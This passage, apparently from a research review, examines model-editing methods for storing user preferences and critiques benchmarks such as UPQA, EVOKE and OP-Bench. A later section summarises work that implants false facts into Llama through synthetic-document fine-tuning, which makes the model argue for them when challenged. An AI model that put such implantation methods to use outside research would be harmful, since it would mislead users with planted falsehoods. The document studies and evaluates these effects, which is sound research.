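UPQA's synonyms and fallback judge should handle many of these differences in wording, but a good reply to an implicit question can also differ from the target in substance.

Researchers could measure this effect by having people write good replies for users whose preferences they know, then marking these replies exactly as in UPQA. If only 70% of these replies passed, an edited model that scored 70% could already be as good as the human writers. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison. With FT-M, a model can pass at least 95% of the implicit questions, but perhaps only by naming the target more often than a good adviser would.

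Marking alone can't explain why ROME scored so much lower than FT-M on implicit questions, because both were tested on the same questions and marked the same way. It is a more plausible explanation for smaller gaps, such as FT-M's 20-point fall with DeepSeek-7B. Reading the 20 or so failed replies would show whether they are generic lists of activities or good suggestions for someone with that preference.

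### What happens when an edit uses more wordings?

If missing overlap is an important cause, an edit with several wordings should generalise better. For example, "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" may overlap little with "hobby" but more with "leisure activity". Huang and colleagues tested this by increasing the cluster size from 1, a standard edit, to 9. Scores rose on both paraphrased and implicit questions, with most of the gain coming by size 3.

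The flattening fits the explanation, since a ninth synonym for "hobby" probably adds little to the first few. The improvement on implicit questions is more informative because the additional wordings are all direct questions, which don't teach the model to give advice. If inference were the only obstacle, these wordings should have helped very little.

However, the cluster printed for the cycling entry includes the literal test question, "What's my hobby?". It also includes a question about favourite leisure activities and one about what to do "when you need to unwind", both close in meaning to the paraphrased test question. Some of the improvement on paraphrases may therefore come from training on near copies of the test question. The literal question is the last of the nine wordings, so a smaller cluster might omit it, depending on how Huang and colleagues chose the wordings. In that case,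 the literal score would measure generalisation for a cluster of three wordings, but recall of a training question for a cluster of nine.

More wordings may also mean more training. An edit trained on nine questions could push the model towards "cycling" more strongly than an edit trained on one, even if the nine questions were all the same. A fair control would compare nine different wordings with "What's my hobby?" repeated nine times. It would also help to test questions to which "cycling" is the wrong answer, because a model that had become more likely to answer "cycling" to everything would improve on implicit questions too. Huang and colleagues report neither control, so their result supports the overlap explanation but doesn't rule out these alternatives.

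### Do edits transfer to related questions?

Survey answers can also test whether an edit about one opinion affects answers about others. In the single-topic experiment by Huang, Chen and Yen with ten respondents, accuracy on the edited questions rose by an average of 49.58 percentage points, compared with 1.60 points on other questions about the same topic and 3.54 points on different topics.

The same-topic average is very uncertain. Changes for individual respondents ranged from a fall of 11.76 points to a rise of 22.58 points, with a standard deviation of 11.07. With ten people, the 95% interval is roughly −6 to 10 points, which includes both no effect and a fairly large one. The interval for other topics is about 1.5 to 5.6 points. The sets of remaining same-topic questions were probably small, since a fall of 11.76 points matches 2 questions out of 17 and a rise of 22.58 points matches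 7 out of 31.

The paper's appendix also lists results for each respondent, but they don't match these averages. Their mean change is about −0.5 points on the same topic and 2.3 points on other topics. Perhaps the two tables come from different runs. In both tables, the edits didn't help more with questions on the same topic than with those on other topics, although the samples are too small to rule out a difference.

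Huang, Chen and Yen conclude that similarity between the model's internal representations tracks transfer better than topic labels do. This would fit the derivation for ROME, because they take their representations from the last token of the subject, at a layer the editing method uses, which is also where ROME reads its key. A question about guns may overlap more there with a question about trust in the police than with another question about guns. An edit to the first question would then affect the police question more, even though its topic label is different.

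The direct evidence for this conclusion is mainly two plots, and the researchers don't report a measure of how closely transfer follows either kind of similarity. A comparison of ways to choose answers for editing adds some support. The researchers grouped 300 answers by their internal representations and picked 20 from across the groups. After editing with these 20, the model reached 38.23% accuracy on the respondent's other answers, compared with 37.56% for 20 randomly chosen answers and about 33.4% before editing. The 0.67-point difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.0451$).

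That result used 18 groups. The same procedure reached 37.37% with 8 groups, slightly below random selection, and 38.40% with 13. Raising the number of edits from 20 to 200 made a much larger difference, increasing accuracy with 18 groups from 38.23% to 44.67%. Choosing answers by internal similarity therefore helps at most slightly on this test, and these results are weak evidence that similarity determines where an edit takes effect.

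Another of their analyses fits the overlap explanation somewhat better. If two questions have similar keys but need different answers, their edits should interfere with each other. The researchers measured how similar each respondent's answers were within the groups, and respondents with more consistent answers gained more on the edited questions (a rank correlation of 0.42, $p = 0.02$). The correlation on the test questions was 0.30, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.11$).

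A more direct test may be possible. Huang, Chen and Yen also asked Gemini to write an implicit question for every survey item, one about a concrete experience from which the person's opinion could be inferred, but they report no scores for these questions. Comparing those scores with the overlap between each implicit question and its edited question would show how much of the difficulty comes from the edit not being activated.

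## Does a high score mean the preference is used only where it belongs?

Suppose an edit makes a model answer "cycling" to everything. This model scores 100% on all four types of question in UPQA's cycling entry, because they all have the same target answer. If the test also included an equal number of questions unrelated to cycling, such as "How long should I boil an egg?", the model would fail all of them and average 50% overall. A model that never mentions cycling would also average 50%, since it would fail the relevant questions and pass the irrelevant ones.

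More generally, let $u$ be the share of relevant questions on which a model uses the preference, and $m$ the share of irrelevant questions on which it misuses it. The average is then

$$\frac{u + (1 - m)}{2}$$

UPQA measures only $u$. With FT-M on Llama3-8B, $u$ was 95% for implicit questions, so the average could be anywhere from 47.5%, if the model always misused the preference, to 97.5%, if it never did. This gap in the test doesn't show that FT-M behaves like the model that always answers "cycling", but research on editing facts gives good reason to measure $m$ as well.

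### How edits of facts spread

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called EVOKE to measure edit overfitting. They also tested the edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. EVOKE has 1,489 edits and four kinds of question to which the target answer is wrong. One edit makes the musician Spike Hughes come from Philadelphia instead of London. The last column of the table adds a similar question for the cycling user.

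| Kind of question | Example from EVOKE | Correct answer | Similar question for the cycling user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | A question about the dish that Hughes's home city is known for | Cheesesteaks | "What should I wear on my head for my hobby?" |
| Prefix distraction | "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from" | London | "My hobby is cycling. What was Winston Churchill's hobby?" |
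| Subject specificity | "The profession of Spike Hughes is" | Musician | "What's the French word for 'hobby'?" |
| Relation specificity | "Max Mosley originates from" | London | "What was Winston Churchill's hobby?" |

The next table gives the average probability of the target answer on GPT-J, an older open model. Ideally, editing would leave these figures unchanged.

| Method | Multi-hop reasoning | Prefix distraction | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
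|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.27% | 4.60% | 0.63% | 0.31% |
| Fine-tuning | 42.51% | 77.43% | 37.50% | 56.46% |
| ROME | 41.03% | 26.13% | 54.15% | 2.51% |
| MEMIT | 25.80% | 18.30% | 33.45% | 0.95% |

ROME edits scored almost perfectly on the usual tests, making the new answer more probable than the old one on 99.90% of edited prompts and 99.27% of paraphrases. But the edited model also gave the new answer an average probability of 54.15% on other questions about the same subject. The correct answer was more probable than the new one in only 6.77% of these cases, down from 80.35% before editing. For example, a model edited to associate Spike Hughes with "Philadelphia" might well give that answer when asked for Hughes's profession.

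Fine-tuning affected both kinds of question, while ROME had little effect on those about other subjects, as expected from a rank-one change tied to the subject's key. A ROME edit could still affect answers about other people's hobbies, because the subject of the UPQA edit is the word "hobby", which also appears in "What's my sister's hobby?" ROME's 54.15% for questions that keep the subject may therefore be a better guide here than its 2.51% for questions about other subjects. However, the model's representation of "hobby" also depends on the words before it, which could limit the spread.

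The spread was smaller on Llama-2-7B, where ROME raised the target's probability on same-subject questions from 0.74% to 21.82%. FT-L caused little overfitting on GPT-J, but it passed only 45.44% of paraphrases, which means many of its edits worked only for the original wording.

Newer models still have the problem. In *REACT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran EVOKE on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After fine-tuning, Llama gave the target an average probability of 89.62% on same-subject questions and 99.76% on same-relation ones. On CounterFact, the fine-tuned model scored 100% on edited prompts and 99.8% on paraphrases, which alone would suggest the edits were almost perfect, but it kept its old answer to only 0.49% of questions outside the scope of the edit.

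Like FT-M, this fine-tuning trains the model to produce the new answer. However, Zhong and colleagues changed three late layers of Llama over up to 25 steps, and the FT-M edits on UPQA may have changed the model much less. The result shows that high scores can hide problems, but it can't be used to estimate how far the UPQA edits spread.

### Attempts to contain the spread

One remedy that Zhang and colleagues tried made overfitting worse. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each new fact and used five of the paraphrases in a MEMIT edit. The model then did better on paraphrased questions but worse on all the overfitting tasks. The researchers suspect that it had learned to produce the target whenever the subject and relation appeared, regardless of phrasing. When they instead used five other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, the model did better on every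 overfitting task.

Clustered edits train the model to give one target answer to as many as nine wordings. The larger clusters that Huang and colleagues used to raise scores on paraphrased and implicit questions may also have made the model apply the preference where it doesn't belong. A safer cluster might also include "What's my sister's hobby?" and "What's the French word for 'hobby'?", each with the answer the unedited model would give.

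Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Learn the Inference, makes the edited model imitate an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. A model that reads "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" can usually name Jobs when asked for the founder without naming him when asked for the company's age. The method has three steps:

1. Put the new fact in the unedited model's prompt, followed by the question for the edit.
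2. Record how the model represents the subject in a later layer, and which probabilities it gives to the next token.
3. Search for an edit that makes the model behave similarly without the fact in its prompt, while still producing the target answer.

The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$$

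The first two terms grow as the edited model's representation and probabilities move away from the recorded ones. The third is the usual loss for failing to produce the target.

On GPT-J, this reduced the target's probability after a ROME edit from 54.15% to 10.18% on same-subject questions, while the paraphrase score fell only from 99.27% to 96.27%. However, the correct answer was still more probable than the target in only 28.38% of same-subject questions, compared with 80.35% before editing.

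For preferences, the remedy would also need a prompted model whose answers are worth imitating. With the preference in its prompt, DeepSeek-7B gave the target answer to fewer than 10% of UPQA's literal questions. If that score reflects what the model would actually generate, the second term would pull the edit away from "cycling" while the third pulled it towards "cycling".

REACT, a method by Zhong and colleagues, leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It finds a direction in the model's internal activations from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain the old or the new answer. It then shifts the activations along this direction only when a trained classifier classifies the input as related to the edit. With Llama 3.1 8B, the target's average probability was 0% on same-subject questions and 0.22% on same-relation ones.

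Even so, the correct answer to same-subject questions had an average probability of only 30.02% with REACT. The average was 56.14% with GRACE, which should leave most of these answers unchanged. REACT may have stopped the model from giving the target answer but also made the correct answer less likely. Its classifier also learned from 10,000 edits to facts. A version for preferences would need many examples of questions where a preference belongs and questions where it doesn't, which UPQA doesn't supply.

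### What UPQA's side-effect test can detect

Huang and colleagues looked for side effects with four general tests: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), NaturalQuestions (real Google queries), GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and natural language inference, or NLI (judging whether one statement follows from another). The scores below are percentages of correct answers, which the researchers say are averaged over five edits.

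| Model and method | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, unedited | 99.40 | 84.80 | 62.00 | 39.60 |
| Llama3-8B, ROME | 99.60 | 85.00 | 61.53 | 39.73 |
| Llama3-8B, FT-M | 99.47 | 85.20 | 62.13 | 39.47 |
| Llama3-8B, LoRA | 99.47 | 84.07 | 61.40 | 38.40 |
| OLMo2-7B, unedited | 99.60 | 83.20 | 58.40 | 37.27 |
| OLMo2-7B, ROME | 99.53 | 83.07 | 57.27 | 35.93 |
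| OLMo2-7B, FT-M | 99.60 | 83.13 | 58.33 | 36.60 |
| OLMo2-7B, LoRA | 99.60 | 83.67 | 58.33 | 36.33 |

The largest change is a 1.34-point fall in OLMo2-7B's NLI score after ROME edits. For the edits tested, these results rule out the extreme case of a model that answers "cycling" to everything. Such a model would get every maths problem wrong, but Llama3-8B still solved 62.13% of them after FT-M edits.

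These scores are weak evidence about whether the edited model misapplies the preference to nearby questions. Suppose one question in 500 mentions a hobby or free time, and the edit makes the model answer all of them wrong. The score would fall by only 0.2 points, which is smaller than many of the differences in the table, yet the assistant could be wrong about the hobbies of everyone the user knows.

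Two of the tests also have problems. The NLI prompt allows only "True" or "False", so guessing would score about 50% if both answers were equally common, but the unedited models scored below 40%. The judge model for NaturalQuestions accepts partial matches and answers that express related ideas, which could hide small errors.

### Comparing the model before and after an edit

Testing nearby questions helps only if the score detects changes in the answers. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual specificity scores can miss large changes, partly because answers that are easy to complete get higher scores. With teacher forcing, the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens on zsRE questions where its own reply agreed with the stored answer and 37.6% where it disagreed, so the score depended very little on whether the model knew the answer.

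Another common score checks only whether the correct answer remains more probable than the edit's target. An invented example shows what this can overlook. A user whose stored hobby is cycling asks "What was Winston Churchill's hobby?", and the model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| writing | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| bricklaying | 0.10 | 0.06 |
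| cycling | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| all other answers together | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The edit passes because "painting" is still more probable than "cycling". But an assistant that picks its answers partly at random would now say "cycling" nearly four times in ten.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its unedited self, without any stored answer. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If $p$ is the probability before the edit and $p^*$ the probability after it, the divergence is

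$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p^*(y \mid x)}$$

For the Churchill question, it is about 0.45. Their other measure is the share of the $k$ most probable tokens that stay the same. If each answer in the example is one token, this share is 100% for $k = 1$, because the top answer hasn't changed, and 67% for $k = 3$, because "cycling" has replaced "bricklaying".

After MEMIT made 2,000 CounterFact edits at once to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model's top token was the same as before on only 76.8% of neighbouring questions. The older score, which is the share of these questions where the correct answer is more probable than the target, fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, which would suggest almost no damage. Between the weakest and strongest settings for protecting other knowledge in MEMIT, the older score moved by only 2.6 points, while the top-token overlap moved from 74.1%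 to 95.4%.

The contrast was greater on zsRE. After editing with another method, RLEdit, the model predicted 36.7% of the stored answer tokens, close to the 38.6% before editing, but its top token was the same as before editing on 1.65% of the questions.

A different first token isn't always a worse answer, since the model might only have replaced "It" with "The". But the comparison is useful for preferences because it is a fairly direct test of Huang and colleagues' objective that an edited model should behave exactly as before on every question outside the edit's scope. It also works when there is no correct answer to store, such as when the question is about the hobby of a sister the user has never mentioned.

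Liu and colleagues compare probabilities only for the token right after the question. But an edited assistant's reply to a request for museum tips could begin with the same words as before the edit and suggest three sentences later that the user cycle there. For an edited assistant, the comparison would need to cover whole replies, with a separate count of how often the target appears.

### Assistants that overuse what they remember

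Researchers who study personalised assistants have built tests for this kind of misuse, although their assistants keep preferences in a memory store or a prompt. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test items for 20 users, based on long invented conversations. The items cover three forms of over-personalisation: bringing up the user's details where they are irrelevant, agreeing too readily with the user, and giving nearly the same reply to different questions.

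The irrelevant cases include 318 questions on unrelated topics and 100 "baiting" questions, which seem connected to the user but aren't. For example, a user who plays basketball asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover. An assistant that brings up basketball injuries has confused the user with the friend. "What's my sister's hobby?" tests an edited model for the same mistake.

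Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 on the baiting questions, where a higher score means less misuse. It scored 59.0 with simple retrieval of past messages and 37.4 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. Across all the models and memory systems, adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

These figures are evidence that assistants misuse memories, and that some memory systems are more prone to this than others. They don't measure how often it happens in ordinary conversations, because Hu and colleagues kept a question only if annotators found the reply with memory inappropriate compared with the reply without it. Some of the drop therefore comes from how they chose the questions.

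The researchers trace part of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems returned notes even when none was relevant, and the models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. An edited model has no notes to retrieve, so it can't fail in exactly this way, but a developer also can't fix it by filtering notes. Filtering and similar remedies improved scores on OP-Bench by up to 20.0%, but the most effective ones often reduced the assistants' ability to recall what users had told them, by up to 8.5%.

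The test for repetition would transfer easily. It turns each reply into a list of numbers $\mathbf{e}_i$ that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity of every pair among $N$ replies:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

An assistant that gives the same reply every time scores 0, so the score could catch a fault that single questions miss. A ride may be a fine suggestion for Saturday, a birthday, a holiday and a free evening, but a user who gets it all four times will probably stop asking. The score also counts similarities of format, so the unedited model's replies to the same questions should be the baseline.

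To adapt the rest of OP-Bench, a researcher could remove the memory store, write one of the user's preferences into the weights, and compare the replies with the unedited model's. The unrelated questions could stay as they are. The researcher would have to choose new baiting questions close to the edited preference, because questions that mislead an assistant with a memory store may not mislead an edited model.

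A more recent benchmark, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), uses more than a million anonymised social media interactions to construct the digital lives of 200 users. Its over-personalisation task tests whether an assistant mentions preferences too often, reveals private details in the wrong setting, or adds personal references to replies that need none. For example, when a user asks for a hotel, the assistant shouldn't mention their past interest in cosmetic surgery. Adding memory affected over-personalisation differently across models, sometimes in opposite directions, whereas in OP-Bench it lowered the overall score in every case.

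Some of Jiang and colleagues' marking rules conflict with the acknowledgement rate that Huang and colleagues used on PrefEval. Jiang and colleagues treat an overly explicit reference, such as "I know you like X", as an outright failure where the rule applies, while the acknowledgement rate counts it as a success. An edit that made the model open every reply with "I know you like cycling" could therefore get a perfect acknowledgement rate and fail Jiang and colleagues' rule every time it applies.

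Their full benchmark would be hard to use on a preference edit because a user's history is about 400,000 tokens long and spans six platforms, whereas an edit in UPQA stores one preference. The marking rules are easier to reuse, especially those about unnecessary, private and overly explicit references.

### Knowing that a preference doesn't apply

An assistant may misuse a preference because it fails to identify the preference as irrelevant, or it may identify the preference as irrelevant and use it anyway. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) separates these causes with two existing benchmarks, BenchPreS and RPEval. Each item contains a request and several preferences, each labeled "Apply" if the reply should reflect it or "Suppress" if it shouldn't.

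The researchers first asked models only for the labels. They reported the share of correct labels separately for preferences to apply, $A$, and preferences to suppress, $B$, and combined the two in a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

A model that applies every preference has $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, so it scores 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

The models then wrote the reply, and a judge model rated its leakage, meaning how much of the unwanted preferences it contained, from 1 to 10. On BenchPreS, Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress, but its replies had a leakage rating of 9.44.

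To find out why, Jang and colleagues asked for the labels and the reply together, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards "Apply" for each preference:

$$s = \ln p(\text{Apply}) - \ln p(\text{Suppress})$$

The model chooses "Apply" when $s$ is above 0. Suppose the stored preference is a love of cycling, and $s$ is 3 when the user asks about the weekend and −1 when the user asks about a tax return. If the instruction to write a reply adds 2 to both scores, they become 5 and 1, and the model now applies the preference to the tax return too. The weekend score is still 4 points higher, so the model can still tell the two requests apart, but it applies the preference too readily.

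The researchers found that the instruction to write a personalised reply moved scores towards "Apply" for all four models on all three datasets. In nearly every case, it hardly changed the models' ability to separate wanted from unwanted preferences. Subtracting the average shift from the scores raised the share of unwanted preferences that Ministral-3-8B labelled correctly on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%.

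Asking for the labels in a separate step, then giving them to the model along with the request, worked even better for some models. Gemma's leakage rating on BenchPreS fell to 1.06, and it still reflected the wanted preferences about as well as before. The gains were smaller on RPEval, where its leakage rating stayed around 5.

Applying this design to edited weights takes care, because the prompt contains no list of preferences to label. Adding "The user likes cycling" would put in the prompt what the edit is supposed to have stored. A researcher could instead ask, "Does my hobby matter for this question?", without naming the hobby, and then compare the answer with the model's reply to the question itself. A model that labels the hobby irrelevant to a tax return and then recommends a bike ride has the fault that Jang and colleagues describe.

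The separate step could also help fix the problem. With LoRA, the edit is stored in small added matrices that a developer can switch off. The system could use the unedited model to check whether the user's hobby is relevant to a question, and switch on the edit only if it is. None of these studies tested this with preference edits, and it would make the system less simple by adding machinery around the model.

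### A matched set for the cycling user

A direct test would pair each relevant question with a similarly worded one where cycling doesn't belong. The similar wording matters because a model can easily avoid mentioning cycling when the question is about boiling eggs.

| Cycling is relevant | Cycling doesn't belong | A good reply to the second question |
|---|---|---|
| "What's my hobby?" | "What's my sister's hobby?" | Says that it doesn't know |
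| "What do I enjoy doing in my free time?" | "What did Winston Churchill enjoy doing in his free time?" | Mentions painting |
| "What should I do this weekend?" | "What should I do this weekend to finish my tax return?" | Lists the steps |
| "How can I get more exercise?" | "How can my cat get more exercise?" | Suggests toys and games |
| "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?" | "Any gear I should buy for my sister's hobby? She climbs." | Suggests climbing gear |

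For the pairs with a literal or paraphrased question, the model could earn a point only if it answered both questions correctly. The model that always answers "cycling" would then score 0, as would one that never mentions cycling.

The other pairs need a different score, since a good weekend plan doesn't have to include a ride. A researcher could collect several replies to each question and count how many mention cycling. Suppose the unedited model mentions it in 15% of weekend plans and 1% of replies about the tax return, and the edited model in 80% and 31%. The edit has raised relevant use by 65 percentage points and misuse by 30. Reporting both numbers is better than subtracting one from the other, because a user may mind an irrelevant mention of cycling much more or much less than a missing one.

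String matching works better for the second column than for implicit questions, since almost any mention of cycling in advice about a tax return is suspicious. It would still flag some harmless replies, such as "I know that you cycle, but you haven't told me your sister's hobby." A person should read the flagged replies, because judge models are only moderately reliable here. Hu and colleagues compared judges with people on 200 replies, half of them over-personalised. For irrelevant personal references, the correlation with human ratings was 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, the judge they chose, and 0.74 for the best model they tried.

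Five pairs illustrate the method but are far too few to measure a misuse rate. Even if an edited model answered 100 questions like those in the second column without misusing the preference, the 95% Wilson interval for its true misuse rate would extend to nearly 4%. At that rate, someone who asked 30 such questions a day would see about one misplaced mention of cycling a day.

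## Does the preference survive long conversations, contrary context and later edits?

A preference stored in a model's weights should persist however long the conversation gets, while one stated in the prompt may have less effect as the user talks about other things. Huang and colleagues tested this on their adapted version of PrefEval. Before each test question, they inserted up to ten turns of unrelated conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chats between people and language models. The prompted models received the user's preference before these turns and the question, while the edited models received only the turns and the question.

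The edited models kept a high acknowledgement rate through all ten turns, while the prompted models' rate fell below 20% by the eighth. Huang and colleagues conclude that personalisation for realistic conversations needs to be in the weights.

The flat line for the edited models is less impressive than it looks. Each extra turn moves a prompted model's preference further from the question, but for an edited model it only adds irrelevant text before a question that may activate the edit by itself. The question in the printed example is about "authentic Thai restaurants", which contains the edit's subject, "restaurants". The judge also accepts any sign that the model is aware of the preference, so a model that added "peanut-free" to every reply would score 100% at every conversation length. A useful control would be to request, after the same ten turns, a restaurant for a colleague who eats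 everything.

### What one reminder does to the comparison

The steep fall for prompting is real. In the original benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from about 80% to below 30% within five turns, averaged over 20 topics. But they also tried some cheap remedies, which Huang and colleagues left out. The simplest is a reminder, one sentence that asks the model to consider the user's earlier preferences before it answers. Amazon Science publishes these percentages of replies that followed the preference, for questions about restaurants on a trip:

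| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 57 | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 98 | 23 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 98 |

Llama3-8B is one of the UPQA models, and the peanut allergy entry belongs to this topic. A reminder contains no information about the user, so the model must still have had access to the preference after ten turns (about 3,000 tokens) without using it. Multiple-choice results support this. At about 3,000 tokens and without a reminder, six models picked the suitable suggestion out of four 42% to 74% of the time, although most models wrote a suitable reply less than 10% of the time. Spotting the odd one out may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

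Huang and colleagues say they left out retrieval because their dataset is small and has no separate body of documents to search, and because Zhao and colleagues had found that retrieval also becomes less accurate in long conversations. The first reason isn't convincing, because Zhao and colleagues searched the conversation itself. They copied the five exchanges most similar to the question into the prompt, and for most models this worked best. Its accuracy declined with length, but at ten turns it would have been a much stronger baseline than a preference left at the top of the conversation.

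Zhao and colleagues also changed a model's weights, by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 80% of the topics to follow whatever preference a user had stated. The fine-tuned model did better than retrieval on the remaining topics, and training with ten inserted turns carried over to conversations with 70. A developer would need to fine-tune the model only once for all users, and each user's preference would stay in the conversation, where the user can correct it.

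Newer models still lose track of preferences, though the tests are harder. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5 and six other models preferences that emerged gradually from a user's reported experiences. Scores fell as the history grew, and fell further when unrelated material came after the preference instead of around it. For GPT-5, a reminder worked about as well as retrieval at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval worked better at 247,000.

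*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra, could predict the survey answers of 42 people who had logged their daily lives for four to six weeks. The best model chose the right answer out of four 55.0% of the time from the logs alone, and 73.2% of the time when it also had a profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers. This tests inferring preferences, which an edit can't help with, so the results are no reason to think that a current model would forget an allergy after ten turns. The case for editing based on this experiment therefore applies mainly to small models whose developer adds neither a reminder nor retrieval.

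### Writing the new answer but choosing the old one

Prompted models could often choose a suitable option that they would not have suggested themselves. Some edited models instead give the new answer when asked an open question, but choose the old one from a list. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, inserted 1,000 facts from zsRE into Llama 3 8B Instruct, then turned each question into a choice between the model's old answer and the edited one. Some versions added "I am uncertain" as a third option. One edited model wrote "DC Universe" when asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, but chose its old answer, "New Gods", from the list. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance.

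They tested AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which uses reinforcement learning to find its weight changes) and UltraEdit (which needs no training). They also put passages of about 60 words before the question to see how easily the model's choice would change. Some passages supported the old answer, some the edited answer, and some a third answer that contradicted both. The first column below gives the percentage of questions for which the model wrote exactly the edited answer, and the other columns give the percentage for which it chose that answer.

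| Model | Writes it | Chooses it, no passage | Passage for the old answer | Passage for the edited answer | Passage for a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

RLEdit raised the written score by more than 54 points but the multiple-choice score by only 8. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the format alone can matter more than the edit. When Gu and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording and the "uncertain" option, the unedited model's average share ranged from 38.4% to 51.3%. Their text also places RLEdit and UltraEdit below the unedited model, whereas their table places both slightly above it. AlphaEdit's gain of about 46 points is too large for the format to explain.

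The other two methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, may still have changed the old belief. The model had to reply with a letter, and an edit that makes it write "DC Universe" after a question about Superman may not make it write "B". RLEdit and UltraEdit change layers 11 to 24, while AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8. A change in earlier layers might affect how the model processes the options as well as what it writes, although Gu and colleagues didn't test this.

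GLIME, an editing method from Jung and colleagues, also trains the model on general examples of better and worse replies, unrelated to the user or the edits. After a long series of edits, a model trained with the full method wrote the right answer 83.0% of the time and chose it from four options 63.3% of the time. Without the general training, the model still wrote the right answer 82.6% of the time but chose it only 1.4% of the time. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the model had probably lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all. A low multiple-choice score can therefore reflect general damage rather than a lost preference, and multiple-choice questions about unedited facts would help to tell the two apart.

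For preferences, the multiple-choice test is close to something people really ask. A user choosing between a bike tour and a cookery course needs the model to recognise which suits them better. UPQA has no questions of this kind. An edited model could score 100% on "What's my hobby?" and still recommend the cookery course to a user whose hobby is cycling.

### Which context should override a preference?

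On this test, a short passage in the prompt influenced answers more than the edit did. With a passage supporting the old answer, AlphaEdit's share fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, lower than the unedited model's 14.0% with the same kind of passage. The unedited model had written these passages, so they may have had an unusually strong effect on its answers. A passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's share to 88.5%, more than AlphaEdit achieved without a passage.

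Whether that is a fault depends on who the text is about. Suppose an edit has stored a user's love of cycling, and the user then pastes in an article that praises swimming, mentions that their husband swims, or writes "My knee's gone, so I swim now." Only the last should change the answer to "What's my hobby?" A preference version of the experiment would need all three cases, because a model that always changed its answer would fail the first two, and one that never did would fail the third. Gu and colleagues didn't need this distinction, because the name of an asteroid's discoverer doesn't depend on who is asking.

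Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, applied more kinds of pressure. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, including the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared AlphaEdit and a carefully chosen system prompt with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Their tests cover three aspects of belief:

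- **Generality:** The model writes software for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, and a judge model checks whether the reply fits the false temperature.
- **Robustness:** The researchers tell the model that its training included something false, ask it to find the error in a text that states the fact, or have another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** A simple classifier, trained on the model's activations for known true and false statements, sorts the implanted fact into one group or the other.

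AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests. The system prompt influenced related tasks but often stopped working when the model was challenged. Document training did well on most tests, except with facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Asking a model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference to beliefs implanted this way. A stricter classifier could still separate most of the implanted facts from real ones, but not the most plausible ones.

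AlphaEdit came first in one study and last in the other, but the studies used different tests, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Gu and colleagues repeated the edited question with options, while Slocum and colleagues asked about consequences several steps away. Slocum's team also had to split each detailed story into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, which may not suit the method. The indirect tests are more relevant to preferences, because a model planning a weekend for a cyclist has to use the preference rather than repeat it, just as a model programming an oven has to use a temperature.

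Slocum and colleagues didn't implant preferences, and they name beliefs about values as a gap in their work. A preference should be easier to implant than most of their facts, since nothing in the model's training contradicts a particular user's love of cycling. But robustness would also make the preference harder to retract in conversation. When challenged, the models trained on documents often argued for the implanted fact, and a user who has given up cycling doesn't want an assistant that argues they still love it. Without ordinary web texts in the training data and a special tag at the start of each invented document, the model also tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions, much as an over-personalised assistant brings up a preference where it isn't relevant.

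### When the user changes their mind

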